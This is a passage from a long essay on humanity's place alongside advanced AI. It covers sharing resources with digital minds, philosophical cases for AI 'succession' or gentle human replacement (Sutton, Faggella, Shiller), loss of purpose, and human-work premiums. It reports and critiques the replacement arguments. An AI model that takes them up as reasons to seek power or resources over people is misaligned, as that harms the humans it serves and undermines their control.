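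In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. The same energy therefore provides 120 times as much life for digital minds as for people. Suppose that 100 people and 12,000 digital minds share enough energy to keep either group alive for a year, but not both, and that a year of life is equally good for a person and a digital mind.

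| How they share the energy | Each person lives | Each digital mind lives | Total years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same length of life for everyone | 6 months | 6 months | 6,050 |
| The same amount of energy for everyone | 3 days | 362 days | About 11,900 |
| Whatever gives the most life in total | Not at all | 12 months | 12,000 |
| The people own the energy and keep it | 12 months | Not at all | 100 |

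Someone who believes that a person and a digital mind matter equally could defend any of these rules, so a law declaring all minds equal would not settle how to allocate electricity. The choice depends on whether fairness concerns lives, shares, totals or property.

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse one being who outweighs a human with many beings who do so together. In the example, if there were only 100 digital minds, they would need less than 1 per cent of the energy, and everyone could live for 362 days. The people go short because there are so many digital minds, even though each one is very efficient.

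A limit on copying could protect people without ranking digital minds below them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would probably restrict how many they had, because the new babies would otherwise soon bankrupt any welfare system. Likewise, digital minds that copied themselves quickly and had an equal right to a universal basic income could drive the payment below what a human needs to live.

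People might instead claim a right to favour their own kind, just as governments spend more on their citizens than on needier foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing one another. Such a right might not exclude machines anyway if it depends on social ties, because a patient may be closer to an AI that has advised her for years than to a stranger on another continent.

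The harshest result comes from simple utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that it would require us to give everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out, unless people were still useful. The reason would be that energy does more good elsewhere, not that people have become worth less. Most other moral theories limit taking from some to benefit others.

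Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would rate this nearly as good as giving the machines everything. If the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, the human share would equal the whole of today's economy. Few people would have to suffer for the machines' sake, as long as the machines or their owners kept to the bargain.

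### Successors

Some writers go further and hold that humanity should make way for its machines. Moravec sees these future machines as our children and heirs. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, has argued since at least 2023 that people should prepare for AI succession and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no single authority that could stop it, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time.

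This is mainly a forecast. If it is right, resistance may be pointless, but people can still regret the outcome. Sutton acknowledged this when he said that we can choose whether to see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future in our place. To qualify, he thinks, a machine would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new forms of value. On his view, keeping the future human forever would be like stopping evolution at the sea snail.

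Derek Shiller makes the most careful case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that we will be able to build machines with minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without our cruelty and diseases. His argument rests on our duties to future people. Most of us think it wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain, even though our choices also affect which people will be born. Shiller sees no good reason to accept a duty not to make the future much worse while rejecting a duty to make it much better at little sacrifice. He argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible and use a lot of land and energy, so once we can make beings with much better lives from the same resources, we should arrange for our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

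Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation would have fewer children, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. People could still have children if they wished. Shiller leaves open whether humanity has an obligation to replace itself, and says only that doing so would be the "good and decent" thing to do. He also answers the objection that struggle gives life depth. If some hardship is good for us, he argues, designers could build in the right amount, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had already given us exactly that amount.

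Shiller's argument depends on the idea that we have reason to create happy beings and can compare their happiness with ours. He doesn't claim that people are worth less than machines. The philosopher Jan Narveson denies that we have reason to create happy beings, because he holds that morality concerns making people happy, not creating more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of Narveson's view gives us no reason to protect the climate for future people whose existence depends on what we do. But someone can avoid that result by giving some weight to future lives and more to people who already exist.

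Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they can feel, are conscious and can reason, so their disappearance would be a loss to the universe. They support making artificial successors only if something like an incurable virus or an overheated climate were about to wipe us out, since machines might then preserve some of what was good about us. Shiller, by contrast, would replace humans even if they were in no danger.

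Part of their case rests on Guy Kahane's idea that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the total value around it. On this view, human beings are enormously important if no one else in the universe has experiences. This argument gives people the least support against Shiller's machines, because a vast population of happy machines would reduce our share of the total. The claim that human life is good in itself doesn't depend on that share, but Shiller can accept it and still say that the machines' lives would be better.

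### What would be wrong with going extinct?

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct and describes three positions.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Extinction would not be bad on these views if it came about because everyone freely chose not to have children. Torres broadly accepts this position but stresses how terrible a violent extinction would be. Shiller's gentle replacement would then not be a tragedy, though that alone is not a reason to bring it about.

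On further-loss views, humanity's absence is an additional loss because art, knowledge, friendship or future happiness would disappear with us. Whether replacement would be such a loss depends on which of these the machines could carry on. Happiness might continue in a different kind of mind, but the warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes mentioned by Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, might not.

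Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy nature. Their reasons don't depend on whether machines surpass people. Most pro-extinctionists oppose killing anyone.

Torres also shows how a definition can hide the disagreement. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count descendants of comparable moral status as human even if they are not biological. Machines could replace every member of our species without causing "human extinction" under such definitions, so two people may both promise to prevent it even if one of them is working to bring about that replacement.

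Even if Shiller's argument is right, it does not excuse what happens to the clerks and crane drivers. If a government closes their hospitals because machines bring in more revenue, it harms living people who never agreed to it, which Shiller's own conditions forbid. His claim that the loss would be small is also doubtful for people who want grandchildren. Scheffler argues that many of us would lose interest in much of what we value if we knew that humanity was about to end. Shiller replies that the last generation need not despair because its artificial descendants would live on, which may comfort people who already think of machines as family.

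The case for succession also fails if the successors feel nothing. Shiller accepts that doubt about machine consciousness is reasonable, and admits that he can't properly defend his assumption. Lavazza and Vilaça think the successors we could realistically build, robots that copy a person's voice, habits and memories, would probably not be conscious as we are. Both still see some value in robots that behaved morally and might one day restart biological life. But until then, it is hard to see who would benefit from the robots' kindness to one another.

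A machine's behaviour may not show whether it is conscious. One proposed test is to ask it about ideas such as reincarnation and leaving one's body, which are supposed to make sense only to a conscious being. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training were restricted. Such models are trained on many human descriptions of these ideas, so passing would be little evidence of consciousness.

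Uncertainty about whether the successors would be conscious might not be enough to persuade someone who wants to maximise expected well-being to reject replacement. If there were a 90 per cent chance that they were conscious, and their lives would then be ten times as good as ours, replacing us would produce nine times as much expected well-being as we have now. But people could keep 0.01 per cent of the resources with almost no loss to the successors, and conscious life would then survive even if the successors felt nothing. Shiller allows that a small number of humans might remain for the sake of diversity. How many could remain depends on how much resources grow, because 0.01 per cent of the resources that now support 8 billion people would support only about 800,000.

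## Would people lose their purpose if nothing depended on them?

A crane driver who keeps his income, his vote and his moral worth may still find that nothing goes wrong when he doesn't work. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which everyone is in this position because AI has turned out well. The machines are safe, people are rich, and no practical purpose requires human effort.

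Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. People would still have to run to get fit and study to learn Portuguese. Under deep redundancy, technology removes the need for that effort too. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book *Deep Utopia* mentions two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep, and AI that edits new skills into their brains.

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. His answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy things like art, sport and conversation, and he points to past groups who lived well without jobs. He also told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that some paid work, such as that of priests, prostitutes and politicians, might survive because customers want a human to do it (Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*). The writer Calum Chace notes that conscious machines could take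 even some of these jobs, if customers wanted the practitioner to be conscious but not necessarily human.

Deep redundancy is much further off. To install a language in someone's brain, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging her memories or personality. Bostrom told Bi that this is a task for mature superintelligence, and that until then the best methods are the old ones, such as reading and thinking. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes a related distinction about today's students. It accepts that a particular exercise can become obsolete, as calculating with logarithm tables did, but doubts that the practice that builds an ability becomes pointless whenever a machine can supply the output. A student who has a machine write her essay doesn't get any better at judging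 whether the essay is right.

Parenting is Bostrom's hardest example. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes an AI nanny that is "flawed in all the right ways" and raises a child better than her father could. If he insists on raising her himself, he seems to be putting his own need for purpose before her welfare. Bostrom replies in the interview with Bi that continuing an existing relationship has value of its own, so something would be lost if a perfect copy replaced the father, even if nobody noticed. That seems right, but it is a better reason to keep the relationship than to keep doing the work, since he could leave the nappies and homework to the nanny and still be her father.

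### What Bostrom thinks would be left

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander sorts Bostrom's answers by how strict a reader is about what counts as cheating. Technology could give someone with no objections endless bliss, and even the feeling that life is full of meaning. Someone who finds that hollow could spend her time appreciating art, or the truths that machines had discovered. Small pleasures wear out more slowly than great books, and Bostrom thinks a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, could be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

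Other readers want difficulty and the chance of failure. Bostrom offers them games and mountain climbing, since climbers could already hire a helicopter to the summit and choose not to. He uses the term "artificial purpose" for goals that people or machines set up in this way. For readers who insist on making a difference to somebody, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Alexander finds this gimmicky and prefers the example of playing for a team that a whole town cares about. Bostrom's last resort is ritual, because a robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for someone else or honour a dead grandmother's request to her grandchildren.

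Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training how much she would lift next year, the gold medal would go to whichever of a few gifted people never missed a session. This is a problem for champions and spectators, but less of one for the thousands of people who run marathons knowing they will finish hours behind the winner. Alexander is more hopeful about places where the machines would not help, so that a climber who fell could die. Somebody would still have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changed his mind while falling.

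On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that people like us would long stay rich and in control among far more capable creatures, or keep the values of today's Western academics. If he is right about control, the social version of the argument would come true first, and few people would have the leisure to worry about purpose.

The philosophical objection comes from Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are entirely redundant can't meet that condition, however happy they are. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton observes that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in his utopia. Bostrom doesn't defend that theory against its rivals, or say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

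### Achievement, necessity and being missed

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher distinguished two of the problems that losing work might cause. Marinescu summarizes them in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*. The severance problem is that machines cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, which reduces their sense of achievement. The agency problem is that people have fewer chances to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues.

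Danaher's own remedy relies heavily on games. A chess player who finds a checkmate nine moves deep has achieved something, even though her phone could have found it instantly, because the rules require her to find it. Games therefore address severance well but do less for agency, since winning at chess seldom helps anyone else.

Marinescu, an economist, thinks attitude matters more than the task. Her example is Hirayama, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days* and takes pride in doing it well. But people need those toilets cleaned, so the example would be a better test of her claim if a machine had already cleaned them every morning before he arrived.

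Roman Yampolskiy calls the loss of purpose "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect AI to disrupt how people spend their days, and so which purposes are open to them. They link ikigai to happiness and long life. The best-known evidence is a 2008 study that followed 43,391 adults in the Ohsaki region of Japan for seven years. After allowing for age, health and habits, those who said they had no ikigai were about 50 per cent more likely to die in that time than those who said they had it. But the people without ikigai were also more likely to be ill or out of work at the start, and no statistical adjustment removes such differences completely, so we can't use the study to estimate how many people would die if machines took their purpose away.

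Mishra (2026), in *Obsolescence without hostility*, calls human obsolescence "extinction by success". Mishra argues that scarcity forced people to take part in common tasks, which gave them roles, and that these roles brought recognition and purpose. On this account, if machines outperform people at production, government and creative work, human action will stop affecting outcomes, and people can't restore its importance just by deciding that their lives matter. Mishra also expects optimization to make everyone more alike, because all parties will converge on whatever works best.

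The history may be roughly right, but it doesn't follow that purpose still needs scarcity. Friendships may have begun because people needed allies, but they continue when that need is gone. A football match also has an uncertain result that only the players can decide, although Mishra could answer that nothing else depends on the score. Calling this future "extinction" is misleading, because nobody has to die in it.

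Restrepo similarly ends his chapter on wages by saying that work gave people the sense that they would be missed. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed". By his formula, once people and compute simply add to each other's output and work earns 1 per cent of national income, losing half the workforce would reduce output by about half of 1 per cent.

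He compares half of humanity now with half of humanity later. If one crane driver resigns today, the port hires another, and within a month the ships are running on time. The people who miss the driver are his friends at work. Under AGI, he would lose his membership of a group that the country can't do without, which may matter a great deal to some people's pride and hardly at all to others'.

### Losing the job and losing the pay

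Real cases usually mix several losses together, and which ones they mix affects what they can tell us.

| | Do machines do it better? | Does anyone need the person's effort? | Lost status | Lost income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur chess player | Yes | Nobody ever did | None | None |
| Lee Sedol, a Go champion | Yes | Fans did, but Go theory needed him less | Large, in his own eyes | Not the reason he gave for retiring |
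| Young mathematicians | Increasingly | Many fear not | Feared | Feared |
| Unemployed worker | Usually not | The employer doesn't | Yes | Yes |
| Unemployed worker reaching pension age | Usually not | No change | Some regained | Little change |

Marinescu cites research showing that people who lose their jobs are more likely to die, and concludes that being without a job is itself harmful. That study, of long-serving workers in Pennsylvania, can't separate the harm of idleness from the harm of lower earnings. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) came closer by following the same West German men, who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, from 1984 to 1989. The ratings dropped when a man became unemployed, and his lost income explained only a small part of the drop.

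Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some received a weekly payment, some earned the same amount in a simple part-time job, and a control group got neither. The job improved psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The researchers created the job for the experiment, so the result mildly supports Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose. But refugees in a camp have very little else to do, and the workers may have believed that somebody needed their work.

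Both studies suggest that a state income alone would not fully replace a job. Marinescu draws the same lesson from an American trial that gave low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, in which early gains in mental health had faded by the second year. But most of those people kept working, so the trial provides little evidence about life without jobs.

The gap may have more to do with status than with idleness. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with life when they retired, while the satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. The unemployed still had no work after retiring, but they were no longer expected to have any. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that unemployment hurt people less in regions where more of their neighbours were unemployed too.

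If everyone became redundant together, then, the shame might largely disappear. But the German retirees still lived in a country that needed workers, and they could look back on having been useful, so their experience can't show how people who had never been useful would feel.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess is a fairly good test of whether people lose interest in an activity once machines outperform them. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in December 2022 the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts are idle, and many people joined because of the pandemic and a television series. Still, a quarter of a century of unbeatable machines plainly didn't put people off the game.

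Losing to a machine was harder on the Go champion Lee Sedol, whom DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat by four games to one in March 2016. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the engineers put the chance of a human playing the program's most famous move at 1 in 10,000, and that Lee called the program creative. He retired in 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became number one there was an entity that could not be defeated. *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (연, 2026) reports that AI had changed what it meant to be a professional. Lee had taken it for granted that he was helping to advance the game's technique.

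So he lost the chance to discover things about Go that nobody else knew, a chance an amateur never had. He had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with the Korean professional association. Younger players stayed, and their play improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 and found that the quality of their decisions barely changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more new moves, which counts against Mishra's prediction of uniformity, although many professionals complain that everyone now copies the same openings.

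Lee said in September 2026 that the gap between him and today's strongest player, Shin Jinseo, was like that between heaven and earth (장 (2026), *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). In a lecture that July, he said AI had widened the gap between top players and the rest because the best players make better use of it (서울신문 (2026), *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해*). Being surpassed by machines therefore hasn't ended people's competition for status, and may have made it more unequal.

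### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians face a harsher test, because universities pay most of them partly to discover things and machines now discover many of those things faster. Three MIT doctoral students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Of these, 69.9 per cent said their probability of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the last couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 9 per cent said it had risen.

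Some of this is about income. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that in the same survey, 76.3 per cent expected AI to make permanent academic jobs harder to get. One respondent asked why a university would pay a postdoc $40,000 a year when it could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI instead. But 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research, and 86 people said they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on, against 6 who would be very happy. Salaries alone don't easily explain those answers, though a solved problem also means one fewer paper on a job application.

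The survey was voluntary, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measured intentions, and although 81 per cent had considered changing their plans, only 8 per cent had decided to. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) reports that young American scientists in general are planning fewer academic careers, amid changes in funding and in policy towards international students. That could account for part of the 69.9 per cent.

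Senior mathematicians have suggested a new purpose for the profession, which is to concentrate on understanding, judgement and communication and give up its concern with who proved what first (Etingof and Gerovitch, *Mathematics of the Future*, 2026). Young mathematicians surveyed for DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ranked understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty above solving problems as reasons for choosing the subject. But more than half said they would leave if the work became digesting proofs that machines had produced.

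The two answers are less contradictory than they look. One respondent compared a machine's proof to a bridge between two peaks. Anyone can cross it safely, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't understand why the bridge has to stand there. Many mathematicians seem to want the understanding that comes from searching, and reading the result is a poor substitute. Respondents also doubted that anyone would fund thousands of young people to explain proofs, or that machines would stay bad at explaining them for long.

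Job security probably matters a lot too. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and has used it to prove new theorems. The same machines outperform both him and the postdocs, but he already has a position and a reputation. One contented professor is weak evidence, and a better test would put the survey's questions to several hundred mathematicians with permanent posts, who risk neither their pay nor much of their standing. If most of them had also lost their motivation, the machines' superiority itself would more likely be the cause.

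Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so it would no longer exist if only machines did it. This definition gives people a reason to continue, but universities don't have to accept it when they set their budgets.

### Would it be a catastrophe by itself?

People may already have lost some of their sense of purpose. Marinescu reports that people in richer countries are less likely to say their lives have meaning or purpose. In 2014 Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found the same pattern across 132 countries and attributed most of it to weaker religion in rich countries. Yet hardly anyone moves from a rich country to a poor one to recover a sense of meaning. People seem to treat the loss as real but bearable, at least when it comes with good hospitals and long lives.

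On Metz's theory, lives that produce nothing of value are less meaningful even if nobody minds, so the loss could still be permanent and drastic. Someone who accepts this theory and values achievement highly could reasonably call universal redundancy an existential catastrophe. The loss would be greatest for scientists and reformers. As Alexander points out, most people today are just getting by, not transforming society.

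The psychological evidence gives less support for calling a loss of purpose a catastrophe. How miserable unemployed people are depends a good deal on what others expect of them, and those expectations can change within a generation, perhaps faster if a society deliberately honours people for something other than work. The first generation might still suffer badly, because someone who has trained for ten years as a mathematician can't easily stop wanting to prove theorems.

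Loss of purpose could do more lasting damage by making people less willing to defend their income and votes. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their only wage. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, despite having unlimited free time. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' newspaper fell by about 60 per cent, even though the unemployed could get it cheaply, while a lighter paper lost far fewer readers. But the most apathetic families were also the poorest, so hunger may have contributed more to their apathy than idleness did.

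Mathematicians have both organised and become more secretive. More than 20 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration in September 2026 against technology companies' use of open problems as benchmarks, and over 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. But DeepTech also describes researchers who no longer discuss unfinished work, and this secrecy will make it harder for them to organise. They stopped after incidents such as one in which a visitor agreed to tackle a group's problem without AI, then emailed them a machine's proof a few days later.

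Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make entertainment and causes far more gripping than today's social media, and direct human energy toward ends that do people no good. People with nothing else to do would presumably be easier to draw in. Their apathy would harm them most while ports still need crane drivers, because workers could still stop the ships by striking.

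## Can people avoid the outcome by choosing what to value?

People judge one another by more than usefulness. Parents don't rank their children by income, and a town may honour a footballer who can no longer play. If people would lose their value because machines outdo them, a society could decide to value them for other reasons. Wiener proposed something like this in 1948 when he called for a society based on values other than buying or selling.

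A decision to keep valuing people can take the form of a moral commitment, a preference or a rule. Suppose a machine teaches reading better than the teacher at a village school. The council may be morally committed to the view that she matters as much as before. The parents may prefer a person in front of the class, even if their children learn more slowly. Or parliament may require every class to have a human teacher. Any of these can exist without the others. A council committed to the teacher's dignity could still retire her on full pay, and a rule could keep her in a classroom where no parent wants her.

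### A commitment to people whatever they can do

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, had already stated the basic claim that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and not from skills or achievements. If that is right, others owe the teacher just as much after a machine outdoes her at every task, because her worth never depended on her work.

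The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, offers a basis that doesn't require belief in God. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she starts from the fact that everyone is "some mother's child". Nobody survives infancy without care, and Kittay thinks this gives each person a claim on others that doesn't grow with ability. The bedridden tenant is still some mother's child after her nephew stops paying the rent, so she keeps her claim even when nobody cares any more.

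In a column for Prospect, the philosopher Sasha Mudd applies the idea to learning. She argues that people rightly value human learning apart from what it produces, because it forms character and teaches people to think for themselves. She thinks human intelligence seems obsolete only to someone who values intelligence purely for its results. Part of her column relies on a contrast between human explanation and the mere prediction of chatbots. That contrast is much less convincing now, but her point about learning doesn't depend on it.

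Some commitments would protect people much less. Al-Rodhan, in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, wants to safeguard human dignity but proposes to link it "to intelligence and agency, not biology alone". That protects people only if a modest amount of intelligence is enough for full dignity.

A commitment to valuing people can't settle whether the moral version of the argument is true. If people had worth only because their society decided they did, the society could remove that worth by deciding otherwise, and the people it then abandoned would have no grounds for complaint. But a widely held commitment can stop officials from treating people as if they were worth less.

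### What people say they would pay

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human, but they didn't have to pay anything to say so. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) ran a study of 654 people with real money at stake. Readers who thought an AI had written a short story rated it lower, but they gave up as much money and time as other readers to finish it.

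In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games. Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with a paddle and a ball, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI wrote the instructions in one attempt, without testing the result. Buyers then named the most they would pay to play the new game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. On average, they offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateur designers' games. Another 180 people in creative jobs, including game developers, made better games than the amateurs but worse ones than the AI.

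The experiment also tested whether buyers cared who the designer was. If they preferred human work for its own sake, labels identifying the designer should have narrowed the AI's lead. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

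This is the best evidence against a human premium, but the games in the experiment involved little human work for buyers to pay a premium for. An AI wrote the code for every game, and the average amateur contributed about 60 words of instructions. By contrast, someone who buys a hand-knitted jumper pays partly for the weeks somebody spent on it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers might behave differently if they knew the producer.

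The economist Alex Imas found more of a premium in art. *What will be scarce?* describes a study in which he and Graelin Mandel had people bid for physical prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 per cent more if it was the only copy than if there were many. For an AI-made print the increase was 21 per cent, perhaps because bidders felt that a machine could always make another. So human makers can charge more for exclusivity. That could support a lot of artists, since each would sell few copies, but only if enough buyers can afford things that others can't have.

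Someone who wants human work also has to recognise it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the effect was about the same whether a human or an AI had made it. At least a third of those who disliked AI art most named an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

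A dishonest seller could therefore charge the human premium for machine-made work by falsely labeling it as human. The experiments on empathy suggest a similar incentive to deceive, because people felt better after reading an AI's reply when they thought a person had written it. A preference for human work can support human workers only if buyers can trust the labels, which requires somebody to check them.

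People's objections to automation also weaken as machines improve. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The public supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with AI as it was in 2025, and 58 per cent if the AI was described as better and cheaper than the workers. They still opposed automating a small group of jobs, however good the machine was. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports that, on a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7, automating the work of clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and family therapists 5.64. Respondents did not have to pay for these preferences, and parents might change their minds if a human childminder cost ten times as much as a machine.

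### How much work could a preference support?

Even a weak preference for human work could in principle support a great deal of it. Trammell shows this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods each person has, and L is the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human service up to 1. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit of each would add, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human service. If L stays at 1, one more unit of human service adds 0.37 whatever the value of K. The table shows what happens as K grows.

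| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more unit | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99% |

Suppose machine-made goods became so abundant that people would pay almost nothing for more of them, while the supply of human time stayed fixed. People would then spend nearly all their income on things they do for one another, such as giving concerts and cooking.

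Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. Natural beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce too, and people could spend their money on those instead. Some people may also never have enough of what machines can provide, such as extra years of life. A rich utilitarian might spend everything on creating happy artificial minds, and if her fortune kept growing, her spending alone could push labour's share of income towards zero.

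People also have limited time. An evening at a human concert can't be spent on entertainment that machines have invented, and if the machines' entertainment is far better, people may skip the concert even if it is free. In Trammell's formula for this case, they spend no time on human performers once an hour with the machine is worth more than an hour with a person. The result is this extreme because the formula gives every hour with a person the same value. Someone who badly wanted one evening a week with other people, and cared much less about a second, would keep the first, but she might well spend it with friends rather than paid performers.

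Imas and Trammell draw different conclusions from past spending. Imas notes that richer households spend more on things like education and restaurant meals, and that sectors with a strong human element employ nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell replies in the comments that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep creating new things to buy. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 per cent of GDP.

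Trammell's figure is too narrow to settle the question because people may value having a human nurse or teacher, not only a human singer. Imas's figure includes nurses, but it is too broad, since hospitals employ them today mainly because no machine can do the whole job. We can't tell from current employment how many nurses would keep their jobs if patients were paying only for human company.

### Jobs that rules reserve for people

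Rules already reserve some work for people. In February 2025, dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that bars employers from using fully automated equipment. They won it after a three-day strike and the threat of another. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, although therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Under Catholic canon law, only an ordained priest can celebrate Mass, which excludes machines regardless of their ability.

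A rule can keep people employed after their work is no longer needed. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so station attendants still have jobs there that hardly exist in other states. Oregon had a similar law from 1951 but began letting drivers across the state serve themselves in 2023. The dockworkers' contract expires in 2030, and if employers could run the ports without dockworkers by then, a strike would no longer force employers to renew it.

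A rule can also keep people in paid jobs without ensuring that they exercise much judgement. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not an algorithm alone, to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment it considers medically unnecessary. But ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in bulk after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

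### Would a rival that used machines win?

The objection from competition is that groups insisting on human involvement will lose to groups that don't. It is strongest for what Forethought calls "contest goods", such as weapons, hacking and legal services, which are valuable mainly to whoever has more or better ones than their rivals. If one country requires an officer to approve every drone strike and its enemy doesn't, the first country may lose the war because of the delay.

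The village school, by contrast, doesn't weaken the country if machines do all the productive work, because neither the teacher nor her pupils would otherwise be making it stronger. Taxpayers pay her salary, but it uses no machine time until she spends it on something machines make.

Using machines to supply its people at all does slow a country's growth. Suppose that in a year a machine can build half of another machine, and that a tenth of all machines wear out. A country that devotes 60 per cent of its machines' time to building more will grow by 20 per cent a year. One that devotes 50 per cent, and uses the rest to supply its people, will grow by 15 per cent. If both start with the same number of machines, the first will have more than eight times as many as the second after 50 years. This is true whether people in the second country use the extra goods to support human teachers or to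 fill their houses with machine-made furniture. The objection is therefore mostly about whether states can be generous to people they don't need without falling behind, and it is about the human role itself only in contests.

A rule can deal with the problem inside a single market because it binds every competitor there. The dockworkers' contract survives partly because a ship carrying goods to New York can't unload them in Rotterdam. A shirt factory lacks that protection because shops can buy shirts from a country without the rule.

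### Whose values, and whose money?

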